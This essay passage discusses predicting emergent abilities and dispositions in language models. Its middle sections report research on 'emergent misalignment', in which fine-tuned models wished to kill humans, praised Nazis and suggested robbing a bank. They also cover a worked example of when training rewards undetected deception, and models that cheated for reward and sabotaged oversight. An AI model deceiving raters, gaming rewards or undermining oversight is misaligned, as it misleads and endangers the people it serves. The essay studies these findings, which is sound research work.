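People also report surprises much more often than ordinary results. If they publish all 30 of the rare successes but only 20 of the other 970 results, the published success rate is 60%, when the true rate is 3%. Failed attempts are even less likely to be published. For example, a story about a model that can unexpectedly play chess spreads widely, but hardly anyone writes about the games it can't play.

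The estimate also assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Butterflies collected on one island can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a new species on another. Similarly, a new model with different data and rewards is more like a new source than another observation from the old one.

These problems are smaller for a single finished model. A company could take a random sample of real conversations, sort the tasks into categories set beforehand, and record failures as well as successes. The Good–Turing estimate would indicate reasonably well how often the model will succeed at a kind of task not yet in the record. Like Bedau's law about gliders, the estimate would rest on repeated observation of one system. It would give no information about the company's next model, and it would not identify the current model's new abilities.

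### Guessing where to look

In a later essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt proposed that an ability is a good candidate for emergence if current models lack it and it would help a model lower its training loss. Arithmetic meets these criteria, and so does learning from examples in the prompt, because recognising the task makes the following tokens easier to predict.

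Steinhardt found that the rule was worse at explaining why models benefit from writing out their reasoning before they answer. Writing it out helped only very large models and made small ones perform worse, because the reasoning they wrote was confused. He therefore added a second rule, to look for cases where a simple method works best now but a more complicated one would work better for a more capable model.

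One of his examples is deception. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer gets 1 if somebody does. If p is the chance that nobody notices, deception earns more on average when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6, which means p > 0.91

Training would discourage deception in a model that gets away with it 90% of the time but encourage it at 92%, so a small gain in skill could produce a large change in behaviour. Steinhardt expected the change to be less abrupt in practice, because the chance of getting away with deception varies from one question to another.

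This kind of reasoning gives developers something definite to test for, unlike a general expectation of surprises. But Steinhardt had tried the rules mainly on abilities he already knew had appeared, and a rule that fits known cases is easier to find than one that predicts the next. The first rule also produces an extremely long list, because almost any skill people use when writing would lower the loss a little. The rule doesn't show which skills a particular model will learn or when. He noted that a model might never learn a useful skill, because other skills could lower the loss instead or the network's design could rule it out.

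### Insecure code and broad misalignment

A surprise from 2025 shows how a first case can help people predict later ones, though it concerns a disposition (what a model tends to do) rather than an ability. In February of that year, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported that training language models to write insecure code had accidentally made them hostile to people. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a reply with a security flaw. Nothing in the data indicated that the code was insecure.

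The team was studying whether models can describe their own habits. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair, but it also rated its own alignment with human values at only 40. The researchers became curious and asked it about unrelated things. When they asked for its wish, it said in one answer that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. It also praised Nazis and suggested dangerous cures for boredom.

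The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight questions after seeing the results, because they produced interesting behaviour. The team had settled on the 48 beforehand, so the lower figure is a better estimate of how common the effect was.

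Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o could presumably have written the same sentences if asked to write a villain's lines. The fine-tuning made it more likely to write them without being asked.

The controls suggest that insecure code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, a model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure replies after the team changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class. The assistant put users at risk without warning them only in the original dataset.

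Before publishing, the team also tested whether other people would have predicted the result. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the team's account, in which the surveyed researchers found the real results highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when they might claim to have expected the result. The test was also easier than making a forecast, because the list had already suggested the idea. If the researchers were surprised even then, few of them would have come up with the result unprompted, which makes it a "surprising surprise" in Ronald and Sipper's terms.

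### What the first case helped people find

Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, offered a tentative explanation. A helpful assistant is unlikely to write insecure code without a warning, but a malicious one might, so making the assistant slightly more malicious lowers the loss on the training examples. Becoming malicious only when writing code would be enough, but none of the examples reward the model for staying helpful elsewhere, so nothing stops the change from spreading.

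If this is right, training on other kinds of harmful replies should have the same effect, and mixing in ordinary helpful replies should weaken it. Researchers have found both. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and Quanta Magazine reports that the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for medical, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports advice, on questions outside those subjects.

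In the broadest test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wrong answers in any of the eight subjects caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

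Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without giving it any to imitate. The first experiments had trained on replies written by a language model, and those replies might have carried traces of a malicious character. A reward is only a number, so the broader change in o3-mini must have originated in the model itself.

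*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code.

Other results were harder to anticipate. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks to get its reward. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs, so size seems to matter. In most cases the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and stopping the training early would have prevented the misalignment with little loss of that skill. Evans, by contrast, had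 seen a difference very early in training.

Small changes to the data can matter too. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect came mostly from a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Measurement is also difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

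Most of these teams did not write down a forecast, so their results only suggest that the first case made the later ones predictable. They had a good reason to look at medical advice and found the effect they were looking for, but teams that found nothing may have been less likely to publish. The best evidence comes from researchers who tried to predict the effect before training.

### Predicting the effect before training

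Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which questions a model would answer harmfully. Before the harmful training, they recorded the network's internal numbers for each training example and 822 other prompts, then measured how far each prompt was from the average of the training examples. After training, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased with distance.

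This makes the spread of misalignment look much less mysterious and helps explain why the form of the data matters. When the team changed the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting bad advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. But the figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each network that worked best. The method also predicts where harm will appear once somebody knows that a dataset causes it, but not whether a new dataset will cause any.

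In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster could estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmful and some not, and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattering users or deliberately doing poor work. They ran the final test on the five most capable models, using datasets that the forecaster had not trained on.

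Chen and colleagues scored forecasts partly by AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. When they simply asked leading language models for forecasts, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The models' training text presumably included much about emergent misalignment, so information about the first surprise was apparently not enough to predict later ones well.

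Their own system scored 0.80. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often each failure appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The system relied most on the breadth rating. This fits the finding that training on bad car advice can make a model recommend robbery, which a forecaster who considered only the subject of the data would miss.

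The improvement is modest. The failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases. A forecaster who knew this rate and assigned it to every case would get a Brier score (here the average squared error) of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.134. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the forecasts apply to open conversation. They also tested only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

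Within about a year and a half, a program could partly predict an effect that had astonished experts. This required thousands of results from many models and datasets, all scored in the same way, which the scattered reports of surprising abilities lack. The program can forecast only the 16 failures on its list. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding some failures from the program during its training and checking whether it can still predict that a dataset will cause some kind of misalignment. They have not yet run this test, which would show whether experience with known surprises helps with unknown ones.

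### Whether the argument extends to consciousness

The many abilities and dispositions that training has produced without anyone planning them are all weakly emergent at most. Chalmers thinks consciousness is strongly emergent, and if he is right, these past surprises may not be a reason to expect training to produce consciousness eventually. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red, and that we can imagine, without contradiction, a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.

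Chalmers thinks further laws of nature connect physical states with conscious ones, so that an exact copy of a conscious brain would also be conscious. If so, consciousness in a machine would not appear at random, and someone who knew the laws could predict it. Knowing that GPT-3 learned to add doesn't help us find those laws.

Chalmers returned to the subject in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). He thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, partly because they seemed to lack unified goals and a "global workspace", a central store that makes information available to the whole system. But he thought developers might well overcome such obstacles within a decade or so, and that people should take the possibility of conscious successors seriously. He based this on theories of consciousness and on how the systems work, not on a general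 rule that large models keep surprising people.

Functionalists would reject the starting point. They hold that a state is conscious because of the role it plays, including how it arises, what other states it leads to and how it affects behaviour. On this view, a full description of that role leaves nothing more to deduce, so consciousness is weakly emergent like everything else in the record. Training could then produce it as a by-product if the right organisation helped a model lower its loss or earn more reward.

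The functionalist reply answers the objection in principle but doesn't supply the missing evidence. People checked GPT-3's sums and learned that it could add, but there is no agreed way to check whether a model is conscious. Asking the model helps little, because models learn from human text how conscious beings talk about their experiences. The record therefore contains no confirmed case of consciousness either arising or failing to arise from training. To argue that a particular model is conscious, even a functionalist would need a theory of which organisation matters and evidence that the model has it.
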